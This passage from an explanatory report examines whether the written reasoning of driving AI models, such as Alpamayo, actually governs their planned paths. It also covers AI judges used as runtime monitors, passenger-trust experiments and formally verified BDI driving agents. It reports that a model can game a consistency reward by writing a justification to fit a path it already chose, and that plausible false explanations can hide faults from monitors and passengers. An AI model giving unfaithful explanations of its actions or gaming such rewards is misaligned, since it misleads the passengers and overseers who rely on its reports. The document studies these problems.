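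A more direct test was to ask the models for a new path after a stated change, such as the light turning red. ORION gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 34%. The images still showed the original scene, though, so a model that gave more weight to its camera images than to the question would also fail the test.

### Why the two studies differ on Alpamayo 1.5

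In the experiments by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text more than any other model did, but it came eleventh of 13 in CausalDriveBench. Both results can hold because a model's text can influence how the car drives and still be wrong about what matters in the scene.

The real conflict comes from a smaller experiment by Chembu and colleagues. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with five different texts, including orders to brake for a red light and to turn left, and saw no change in the model's path. They tested only one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light at an open junction. The images left little doubt about what to do, and Nguyen and colleagues found that text has the least influence in such cases. Chembu and colleagues also judged the result from plotted paths, where a shift of half a metre might be easy to miss.

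But it is harder to explain why their result stayed the same when they hid both the images and the car's past movement from the model. A model that responds to text at all should have done so when it had nothing else to rely on. Perhaps the replacement text never reached Alpamayo's path generator. The experiment can't rule this out, because it includes no case in which new text changed Alpamayo's path. It also used only one scene, so it deserves less weight than the evidence from Manalu and colleagues, who used 349 recorded events in the format that Alpamayo was built for, and from Nguyen and colleagues, who found an effect in the same direction with separate software.

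### Rewarding text and paths that agree

Reinforcement learning can strengthen the connection. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1.5 this way, with a reward for agreement between text and path. Nguyen and colleagues found text effects three to five times weaker in the earlier Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference to the reward, but they also say that version 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues, however, describe the two models as differing only in this final training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about the other changes, the reward may explain only part of the difference.

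A model's driving can improve without its stated reasoning improving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

Their alternative is a scoring model called Pinocchio, which checks five links in each output: whether the scene description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They trained the same driving model with different rewards and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

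| Reward | All five links consistent | Justification fits path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Compared with a reward for path accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points but made the paths about 4% less accurate. Google's Gemini both judged the consistency and supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from, so part of the gain may be a closer match to Gemini's labels. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini on a sample of 100 outputs.

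Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both text and path only 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

A reward for agreement is also flawed because a model can earn it by choosing a path from the images and then writing a sentence to match. Foutter and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't prove that the path depended on the text. Only tests like the edits made by Manalu and colleagues can show whether it did.

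Chembu and colleagues suspect that such rewards can do harm. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 34 percentage points lower on their causal questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, the model they treat as its parent. They suggest that rewarding agreement tied its reasoning to typical driving and penalised correct answers about unusual cases. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, lost only 2 points. Their hypothesis rests on three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it by retraining one of them with a different reward.

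### Learning from a planner's own record

Most driving VLAs learn from explanations that people or other models wrote after the event. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its training text from three rule-based planners, which are conventional software. The researchers ran the planners in simulation and recorded the steps each one took to choose its path, so the explanations are based on the rules that caused the actions.

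A program turned each record into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the options considered, and the decision. For a car behind a slower van, these might be the lane and speed, the minimum gap, the rejected option of overtaking, and the decision to slow down. The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write this text and then the planner's path.

Compared with training on paths alone, training with the detailed text cut the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres with three cameras, and from 0.54 to 0.26 metres with eight. The share of paths that missed by more than a set limit fell from 8.30% to 6.40% with three cameras, and from 10.13% to 5.99% with eight. A shorter version of the text gave most of the benefit. The tests scored the model against the rule-based planner's path, so the figures measure how well it copied the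 planner, including the planner's mistakes. The model never controlled a car, even in simulation.

Gao and colleagues argue that the text is tied to the motion "by construction". This is true of the planner, whose recorded steps selected the path, but the trained model can still compute a path from the images without using the text. The gain in accuracy shows that the text is useful in training, but it doesn't show whether the finished model acts on it. Gao and colleagues report no test in which they edited the trained model's text to see if its path changed.

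### Comparing the text with the path while driving

Yu and colleagues check each output before the car acts on it, without changing the driving model. This is a form of runtime verification. The sentence serves as the specification, and another AI model, the judge, assesses whether the path matches it. In the basic version, the judge receives the path as coordinates. A lane-aware version uses a map to add the car's distance from the centre of its lane, so that the judge doesn't mistake a bend in the road for a change of direction.

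They tested both on the 100 outputs with reliable text, 26 of which had a path that did not match. They scored each monitor with a measure called F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor caught 21 mismatches, missed 5 and raised 4 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. With coordinates alone, the same judge caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61. Lane information raised the range of F1 scores across four judges from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

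Annotators rated 27% of the paths that did not match the model's text unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths whichever judge it used. The other two matched their text, so comparing text with path could not reveal the danger. The monitor also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths, depending on the judge. If a car braked for every alarm, these false alarms would cause a new kind of phantom braking.

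Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second in the simulator. Only one AI judge, Jev 1.14, came close to keeping up, at about a tenth of a second per check, and it had the lowest lane-aware score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per check, during which Alpamayo would make about 38 new plans. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5. Checking only some plans may be enough because consecutive plans overlap, but nobody has tested how many need to be checked.

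The monitor also depends on the text being correct. Yu and colleagues had people remove the unreliable third of the texts before the test, but no one would do this for a car on the road. If Alpamayo wrote that the road was clear and the path continued towards a pedestrian, the two would match and the monitor would give no warning. A passenger who read the text might also feel reassured. These error rates may not apply to Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor Nvidia released in August 2026.

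Developers also have a reason to build models that produce no text at all, because generating it takes time. Tang and colleagues cite OneVL, a driving model that replaces written reasoning with a few internal vectors. It scored 88.8 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.3 and took 6.58 seconds. Without written reasoning, a monitor like the one Yu and colleagues built would have nothing to compare the path with.

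## What surprises and explanations do to trust

### What the polls ask

Most people in the United States and Britain do not trust self-driving cars, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people in February, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. According to its *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of US adults would be "not too or not at all comfortable" riding in one, and only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults how much they would trust a driverless taxi, 74% answered "not very much" or "not at all". The majority was smaller when Marist Poll asked about behaviour. In July 2025, 56% of 1,542 adults thought it unlikely that they would try a service such as Waymo, according to *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025).

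Britons are even more wary. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 85% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable with the cars, even though they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human drivers.

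Pollsters seldom ask whether people distrust self-driving cars because they can't understand them. In a survey by the British insurance site Quotezone, reported by Swansea Bay News, the leading concerns were accidents (24%), technical failures (18%), the loss of human control (17%) and hacking (12%). GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (2026) describes another survey, of 2,000 UK adults, in which 38% worried about a malfunction. Someone who fears a malfunction because nobody can read the software would give the same answer as someone who fears one because of crashes in the news.

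*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, but the researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it. The polls with known dates were taken before California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, so they can't show how the ban affected opinion.

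### Wrong explanations of good driving

Experiments can test the effect of explanations more directly by changing what people hear about a car but not how it drives. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early example, a 2015 simulator study by Koo and colleagues. Some messages told drivers how the car was acting, others told them why, and others did both. Drivers were safest when they heard both, but they preferred to hear only the reason. A company that chose its messages by customer preference would therefore have picked the less safe design.

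Kaufman and colleagues then tested the effect of wrong explanations. They made short simulator videos of a self-driving car in awkward situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an object falling off the vehicle ahead. Each of 232 participants watched nine situations in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, and only the message shown on the dashboard and read aloud changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave a cyclist as the reason instead. The third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

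After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control themselves.

| Message | Comfort relying on the car | Would rely on the car | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in the car's driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, right reason | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
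| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

The last column surprised the researchers because people rated the driving lower even though they had watched the same driving each time. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the false message described a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

The participants may not have been unreasonable. If the messages come from the same perception system that steers the car, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence of a fault that could matter at the next crossing. If a separate program writes the messages, the mistake is much weaker evidence about the driving. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were watching, and most passengers can't either.

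People's willingness to rely on the car also depended on the driving situation. It was lower in scenes they rated as more harmful but higher in scenes they rated as harder to drive, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. The loss of trust seems to have been limited to individual scenes, since participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the 27 videos as before. The only significant change was that they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

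### Details that expose mistakes

If wrong explanations reduce trust, a company might be tempted to make its explanations too vague to be wrong. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) compared vague and specific explanations with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three automated rides of roughly four to five minutes. On one ride, the car's voice used only general terms, calling a red light a "traffic sign" and a cyclist a "vehicle". On the other two, it used specific terms and revealed perception mistakes that the researchers had planted, though these never affected the driving.

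Participants rated each ride on seven-point scales.

| Ride | Wrong explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None that a passenger could notice | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People became more anxious when detailed explanations showed that the car kept misidentifying things. Detail alone did not make them anxious, since the vague ride and the detailed ride with one error scored almost the same. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the vehicle's decisions. The vague ride differed from the ride with one error by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant, although according to the paper's abstract, vague explanations lowered feelings of safety.

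For a passenger, the anxiety on the third ride was pointless, because the errors were harmless and there was nothing to take over. But a real car that misidentified half of what it described would probably make driving mistakes too, and a driver supervising it should be nervous. Vague wording would have hidden the fault and kept the safety rating about a point higher. A company could therefore gain trust by making its explanations less informative.

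Neither experiment included a car that gave no explanations, so neither can show that accurate explanations raise trust above what people would feel without any. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, left out a ride without explanations because earlier research had found benefits from explanations, including placebo explanations that contain no helpful information. But the placebo finding is a reason to include that ride. If explanations with no helpful information can make people feel better, a rise in trust doesn't show that people learned anything from an explanation.

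### Predictability and the timing of messages

People can also learn to trust or distrust a car from its movements. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove a simulated car while an automated one tried to merge into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the automated car's software, with 20 merge attempts in a row for each. The first version moved predictably and signalled that it would give way. The second kept drivers unsure what it would do, so that they would hold back and let it in. The third switched between these two behaviours.

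Drivers rated how far they trusted the car to behave safely, and the median score was 5 out of 7 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the mixed one. Comfort scores, in the same order, were 5, 2 and 4. But the drivers also took advantage of the predictable car, and blocked it more as the merges went on. A robotaxi company therefore has a commercial reason to make its cars a little harder to predict, even though drivers would trust them somewhat less.

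The experiment doesn't isolate predictability, though, because the predictable car was also the polite one. Drivers may have trusted it because it gave way to them. Mun and colleagues tested a predictable but assertive version on simulated drivers, who blocked it about as often as they blocked the polite one. That helps explain why drivers yield, but simulated drivers can't report whether they trust a car.

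The timing of a self-driving car's messages affects passengers' annoyance more than their trust in the car. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two voice systems with 41 people who sat in the passenger seat of a virtual self-driving car and watched the road or used a phone. One system announced every event immediately. The other announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds and did not announce three events, including a pedestrian crossing in front of the car when the passenger was already watching the road.

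People rated the selective system as less of an interruption than the system that announced everything (2.14 against 3.71 out of 7), but their average trust in its decisions about when to speak was almost the same (4.96 against 4.95). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust runs from −0.46 to 0.49, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Small differences in such ratings also call for caution, because people rated the selective system as 0.56 points more of an interruption in the emergency-vehicle scene, where both systems played the same recording at the same moment.

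Although the averages were equal, passengers differed in which system they trusted more. People who already trusted self-driving cars tended to trust the selective system more than the talkative one, while people who distrusted them tended to do the opposite (r = 0.72). Some passengers took silence to mean that nothing needed saying. Another complained that it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". This passenger wanted only confirmation that the car had noticed something, not a reason for its action. Such confirmation can falsely reassure people, because a car's planner may not use what its perception system detects.

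### Leaving the car in control

Most of these results come from people's answers to questions. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, also recorded whether people relied on the automation. Sixteen drivers crossed a simulated city in a car whose automation they could switch on and off. At intersections they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. The automation could complete the whole route without an error, but nobody told the drivers this.

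The researchers fitted a small model to each driver, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Trust changes every second according to

next trust = a × current trust + b × roadworks + c

where "roadworks" is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, or perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

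Because drivers have different thresholds, a driver who trusts the automation less may rely on it more. A driver with a trust level of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 will leave the automation off, unless risk or workload changes the decision, while one with a trust level of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 will switch it on. In the fitted models, trust crossed its threshold for nine of the 16 drivers, and perceived risk alone crossed its own threshold for three others.

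In the fitted model, drivers on average trusted the car less around roadworks. This loss of trust was a mistake in the simulator, where the car handled all the roadworks, but it would have been good judgement in a Waymo car in 2026.

The model matched the recorded use of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13 drivers, but this result makes the model look better than it is. For three of them it predicted no switching at all, and a model that always predicts "on" will do well for anyone who rarely switches. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted seven of the better models to the first half of the drive and tested them on the second half, only four stayed above 80%.

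### Four combinations of explanation and driving

Whether an explanation should raise trust depends on whether it gives the real cause of the action and whether the car is driving well. The table shows the likely effect of each combination.

| | The car drives well | The car drives badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation gives the real cause** | "Braking for a pedestrian", and there is one. Trust rises with good reason, at least for scenes of this kind. | "Braking for a stopped vehicle" on an empty road. Trust falls, as it should. |
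| **The explanation gives a false cause** | If the passenger notices, trust may fall further than the driving deserves. If not, it rises without warrant. | If the cause sounds plausible, such as a nearby cone, trust survives or rises when it should fall. |

Trust rises without good reason whenever a false explanation fits what the passenger can see, as in the bottom row. This is more dangerous when the driving is bad, because the explanation hides a fault that the passenger might otherwise have noticed. When the driving is good, a false explanation does no harm on that ride, but it gives the passenger a wrong idea of how the car works, which may mislead them in another situation.

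Passengers can check an explanation against the road but not against what the network computed. They will notice if the car calls a pedestrian a cyclist, but not if it gives a closed lane as its reason when it was really reacting to a worker's orange jacket. A faithful explanation of a mistake may therefore seem worse to them than an invented one. If the car brakes for a vehicle that isn't there and the display reports a stopped vehicle, the passenger sees an obvious error, whereas "braking for the cone" would sound sensible if there were a cone nearby. A company that tuned its explanations to passengers' ratings would thus tend to make them less faithful, and the reasoning that driving VLAs state is already only loosely connected to the path they plan.

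The experiments provide much better evidence for the left-hand column than for the right. Kaufman and colleagues discarded three of their 27 situations because the car had driven imperfectly in them. The studies they review suggest that people lose trust quickly when a car drives badly, that the loss can last, and that explanations do little to build trust while the car keeps driving badly. They also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues on other kinds of AI, in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. In the online study of concept explanations, one wrong explanation also swayed people. None of these studies directly tests what happens when a car gives a plausible excuse for a real driving error.

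### Why higher trust can be worse

An experiment that reports a rise in average trust has not shown that anyone is better off. Suppose a car meets 100 situations and copes with all 90 on ordinary streets but fails at all ten closed lanes. Before each one, a passenger states the chance that the car will cope. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

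Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the car copes and 0 if it fails, so a lower score is better.

| Passenger | Forecast on ordinary streets | Forecast at closed lanes | Average trust | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Ben | 98% | 18% | 90% | 0.004 |
| Cleo | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.096 |

Ana and Ben have the same average trust, which exactly matches the car's overall success rate, but only Ben knows where the car will fail. An explanation that led Ana to trust the car as Cleo does would raise her average trust by eight points but make her forecasts worse. If it led her to trust the car as Ben does, she would know where the car will fail, but a study that measured only average trust would show no benefit because her average would not change.

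Researchers measuring reliance have to count necessary and unnecessary takeovers separately, because a drop in the total can hide missed failures. For example, a supervising driver might take over in 24 of 100 situations, including six of the ten in which the car would have failed. With a reassuring display, the driver might take over in only 12, including three of the ten. Reliance has gone up and the ride is smoother, but the driver now misses seven failures instead of four.

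Under Benk and Sokol's stricter definition, trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers could also test for this by making the car more or less reliable for some participants and changing only the tone of its voice for others. Calibrated trust should change with the car's reliability but not with its voice.

Questionnaires are a weaker tool for detecting overtrust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that designers should aim for moderate to high trust and treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a warning of overtrust. They based their score ranges on 938 people's views of facial recognition and biometric payments, not cars. The warning is sensible, but a rating alone can't show that trust is too high, because the same answer could be right for a reliable car and wrong for a less reliable one.

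By this standard, the experiments on explanations and timing have not measured calibration, because their cars never failed and a well-informed passenger had no failure to anticipate. The simulator study by Jeevanandam and Jain comes closest. Its automation was flawless, so every time a driver switched it off counts in hindsight as disuse. But without failures, the study could not detect misuse.

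### How much weight the experiments can bear

The finding that wrong explanations lower people's ratings is well supported. Kaufman and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of all three versions, and the versions ranked in the same order in nearly every situation. But seeing the same scene three times with different messages makes the messages stand out, and participants afterwards rated the explanation's accuracy as more important to them than the quality of the driving. A passenger who hears one message on one ride may care much less about its accuracy.

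The participants in these experiments are also a poor guide to how a regular robotaxi customer or a nervous 70-year-old will react. In the video study, their average age was 23.6, and some were undergraduates taking part for course credit. In the experiment on message timing, everyone was between 19 and 30, and 33 of the 41 had no experience of automated vehicles.

Nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and choosing "take control myself" after a video has no real consequences. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. On a real road, a wrong message might frighten people more, or they might ignore it because they are looking at their phones. Physical measures have not resolved this. Omeiza and colleagues found that people pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe about three times as often on the ride with many errors as on the one with few (4.9 presses against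 1.6), but their eye movements had no significant link with their anxiety.

Participants also saw little driving. The 27 videos lasted 10 to 30 seconds each, or at most 13.5 minutes in total, and the three virtual-reality rides together lasted about 14 minutes. A daily robotaxi commuter will exceed that within a day or two, and the experiments don't show whether the effect of an explanation grows, fades or reverses after a month.

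### Riding compared with explaining

In the Pew Research Center survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. No explanation tested in the experiments produced a gap that large, though the scales are too different for a direct comparison.

Much of the gap between riders and non-riders could exist before they ride, because people who like the idea are more likely to try it. Pew's figures imply that about 30% of people who are very comfortable with the idea have taken a ride, against about 3% of everyone else. Riding could have changed no one's mind and the figures would look the same if very comfortable people were nine times as likely to book a ride. Riders also differ in income. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* surveyed 8,567 US adults in early 2026, and the TBD National Center,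 which ran the survey, reports that 12.6% of the highest-income group had taken a ride, compared with 3.4% of the lowest.

Comparing places avoids part of this problem, since most residents did not choose to have robotaxis on their streets. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that in the city, where the cars are a common sight, 42% of 1,077 registered voters called them "a good thing" and 18% reacted negatively. InsideEVs' *How America Feels About Robotaxis* reports a survey in which 56% of women in areas served by Waymo worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, but Waymo also chose which cities to enter, and San Franciscans may have been keener on new technology before the cars arrived.

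Studies that follow the same people over time would give better evidence, but there are few of them. Jeevanandam and Jain conclude that their drivers' trust rose steadily during the drive, because the constant c in the trust equation was positive on average. But a positive c can go with rising or falling trust, depending on where the driver starts. With a = 0.99 and c = 0.007, a driver who starts at a trust level of 0.9 drops to 0.898 after one second and keeps falling towards 0.7.

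Even if riding builds trust, it is a poor way to calibrate that trust for rare failures. If a car fails on one ride in 1,000, a passenger still has a 90% chance of taking 100 rides without a problem. If it fails on one in 100,000, the chance is 99.9%. The second car fails a hundredth as often, but 100 smooth rides are only about 1.1 times as likely in it. An explanation can sometimes do better, because it may expose a fault before the fault causes harm, as the display in Motional's test car did with cyclists.

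## Decision programs whose reasons can be read and checked

A driving VLA generates a written explanation for its driving, but its path may not depend on that explanation. People can instead write the decision-making program themselves, in a form that records the reasons for its decisions as it runs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) proposes this for vehicles, satellites and rescue robots. In a vehicle, one component handles continuous control, such as holding a lane, while the separate decision-making program makes decisions a human driver would otherwise make, such as when to enter a junction.

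The program is a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning, but here a belief is only a statement stored in the program's memory, such as "someone is crossing", and it may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently working on. Programmers also write plans, each listing the actions to take when certain beliefs and goals are present.

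Learned components can still handle tasks that rules handle badly. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using these components only for tasks such as recognising objects, while keeping high-level decisions in logic that people can inspect.

### One junction, step by step

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, wrote an agent that follows three junction rules from the UK Highway Code. Rule 170 covers watching for other road users and waiting for a safe gap, rule 171 covers stop signs, and rule 172 covers giving way. They used Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, and simulated the junction as a grid of nine squares. One of the agent's plans reads:

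`+for_road_users(S,T) : { B road_user(S,T) } <- +busy_roadjunction, wait;`

The part before the colon is the trigger, which is new information about the square (S,T). The braces hold a condition, where B stands for belief. The plan applies only if the agent has recorded a road user on that square. The part after the arrow adds the belief that the junction is busy and makes the car wait.

Suppose the car reaches a stop sign while a pedestrian is on square (1,0), which the car might drive into. The agent's plans then produce this sequence:

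| Step | New information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car is at the junction | Check the sign |
| 2 | It is a stop sign | Record "stopped" and adopt the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171 |
| 3 | The new goal | Watch square (1,0) |
| 4 | A road user is on (1,0) | Record "junction busy" and wait |
| 5 | The road user has gone | Record "junction free" and check for a safe gap |
| 6 | There is a safe gap | Enter |

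To find out why the car stopped, an investigator starts at the "wait" command in step 4 and reads the log backwards. The car waited because the agent had recorded a road user on (1,0). The agent was checking that square because its goal was to enter the junction under rules 170 and 171, and it had that goal because it had found a stop sign. The programmers put the rule numbers in the goal's name so that anyone reading the log could see which rules applied.

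An engineer can use the log to answer all three kinds of "why". The recorded road user caused the wait, and rule 170 justifies it. For the counterfactual, the engineer can delete the agent's belief about the road user, run the program again and see the agent go straight to checking for a gap. The explanation is faithful to the agent's decision because it cites the condition that the program tested.

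*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that does this reading automatically. It stores the main events in a run, such as a new belief or the choice of a plan, and works back from the action the user asks about. A dictionary written for each application then replaces terms like "road_user(1,0)" with ordinary words.

A full answer can be long, and people often want to know only why the car did one thing instead of another. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) therefore removes from the answer everything that the two options have in common. In his example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent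 had a card, and it preferred using its own.

Winikoff also tested such answers on people and found some evidence that the contrastive ones increased trust and perceived understanding. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. So passengers may not find an answer useful even if it comes from a faithful record.

The record also covers only what passes through the agent. If a separate emergency system brakes, as happened with the cyclists on Motional's test track, the agent's log won't contain the reason. To avoid this gap, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, would send all of a robot's information through the agent and an attached "explainer". The explainer could also try out a forbidden instruction without carrying it out,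 to answer "why can't you go there?" before anything goes wrong. They illustrate the design with examples from a nuclear waste store but have not built it.

### Exploring every run

Engineers can use a log to explain one run after it has happened, whereas model checking examines every run a program could have. The checker starts the program and tries each possibility wherever the next input could vary. It stores every state it reaches (the agent's beliefs, goals and unfinished plans) and goes back to try another possibility when it reaches a state it has already stored. If a state violates the required property, the checker outputs the run that led there, and engineers can replay it.

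Many model checkers work on a simplified model of the software. AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's actual code, which is slower but leaves no gap between the model and the program. Alves and colleagues used it to check this property, among others:

□ ( D(av, enter) → ¬B(av, road_user(1,0)) )

The box □ means "at every moment", the arrow → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". D(av, enter) is true when the agent, named "av", performs the action "enter". B(av, road_user(1,0)) is true when the agent believes there is a road user on square (1,0). The formula therefore means that the agent never enters the junction while it believes there is a road user on that square.

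Another of their properties concerns the explanation itself, requiring that whenever the agent waits, its beliefs include a road user on (1,0) and a busy junction. Once AJPF has proved this, engineers know before the car drives that every "wait" in this scenario will have that reason. Testing, however extensive, could not establish the same for the sentences a driving VLA produces.

AJPF found no violation of any of the 12 properties. Each check took between 6 and 10 seconds on a laptop and covered 703 distinct states. There are so few states because the agent uses statements like "safe gap" instead of distances and speeds.

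Dennis and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. An engineer needs a model of the road and everyone on it to prove a conventional safety property, □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. The researchers instead check □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. This requires only the program and a list of its possible inputs, and AJPF can try every combination of those inputs, however unlikely.

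### A taxi and a platoon

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used AJPF to check the decisions of a single car. Their agent drives a taxi around a simulated grid, where obstacles sometimes make a collision unavoidable. They proved that the agent then always chooses to hit an obstacle that would do little damage if there is one, and otherwise one that would do moderate damage. The check covered 25,465 states, for one ride and three fixed obstacles.

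The property refers to damage to the vehicle. The simulation contained no people, but on a street the same property would favour hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether it is what they want.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified a system closer to a real product, a platoon in which a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically at short distances. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, then grants permission. The joining driver changes lane by hand, then automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering.

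AJPF proved, among other things, that a vehicle's agent begins the lane change only if it believes the leader has agreed, and switches on automatic steering only if it believes the vehicle ahead is close enough. The agent check took about 12 hours because of the number of possible input combinations. Ten yes-or-no inputs can combine in 1,024 ways at one step and in more than a million ways over two steps.

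AJPF could not check the whole platoon at once or handle time. For those tasks, the researchers built a simplified model of a leader and three followers and checked it with Uppaal, a tool for systems with clocks. Uppaal checked each property in less than three seconds and confirmed, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds under the assumed timings. But the researchers made this model by hand, so its results apply to the real code only if the model matches the code.

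They also had to leave out the procedures for delayed messages, including the one that breaks up the platoon when the delay is too long. AJPF could not verify any property when these procedures were included. The proof therefore does not cover late messages, where it would be most valuable because they are among the most likely causes of trouble in a platoon.

### Traffic rules as formulas

Alves and colleagues also wrote the three junction rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "always" and "until", to ordinary logic. With rules in this form, a program can check which of them a manoeuvre obeys or breaks, and the rule can serve as the justification. According to Alves and colleagues, Rizaldi's group formalised three German overtaking rules and checked them with a theorem prover, and Bhuiyan's group formalised an Australian one.

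Translation can go wrong even for simple rules. For a junction with a stop sign, the core of the formula by Alves and colleagues is:

stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and p U q means that p holds until q does. The formula is supposed to make the car stop until there is a safe gap that lasts until it enters. But if q is already true at the start, p never has to hold. A car that arrives to find a safe gap can satisfy the formula without stopping, although rule 171 requires a stop even on an empty road. The formula allows the same rolling stop that Tesla's network learned from human drivers, but anyone who knows the notation can find the mistake in the formula and fix it by adding "¬enter U stop", which means that the car does not enter until it has stopped.

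Permissions are another problem, because temporal logic describes what happens and has no symbol for what is allowed. In the earlier paper *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher translated "may enter" as "eventually enters", which turns a permission into a requirement. Bhuiyan's group used a logic with separate symbols for permissions and obligations, and priorities for rules that conflict.

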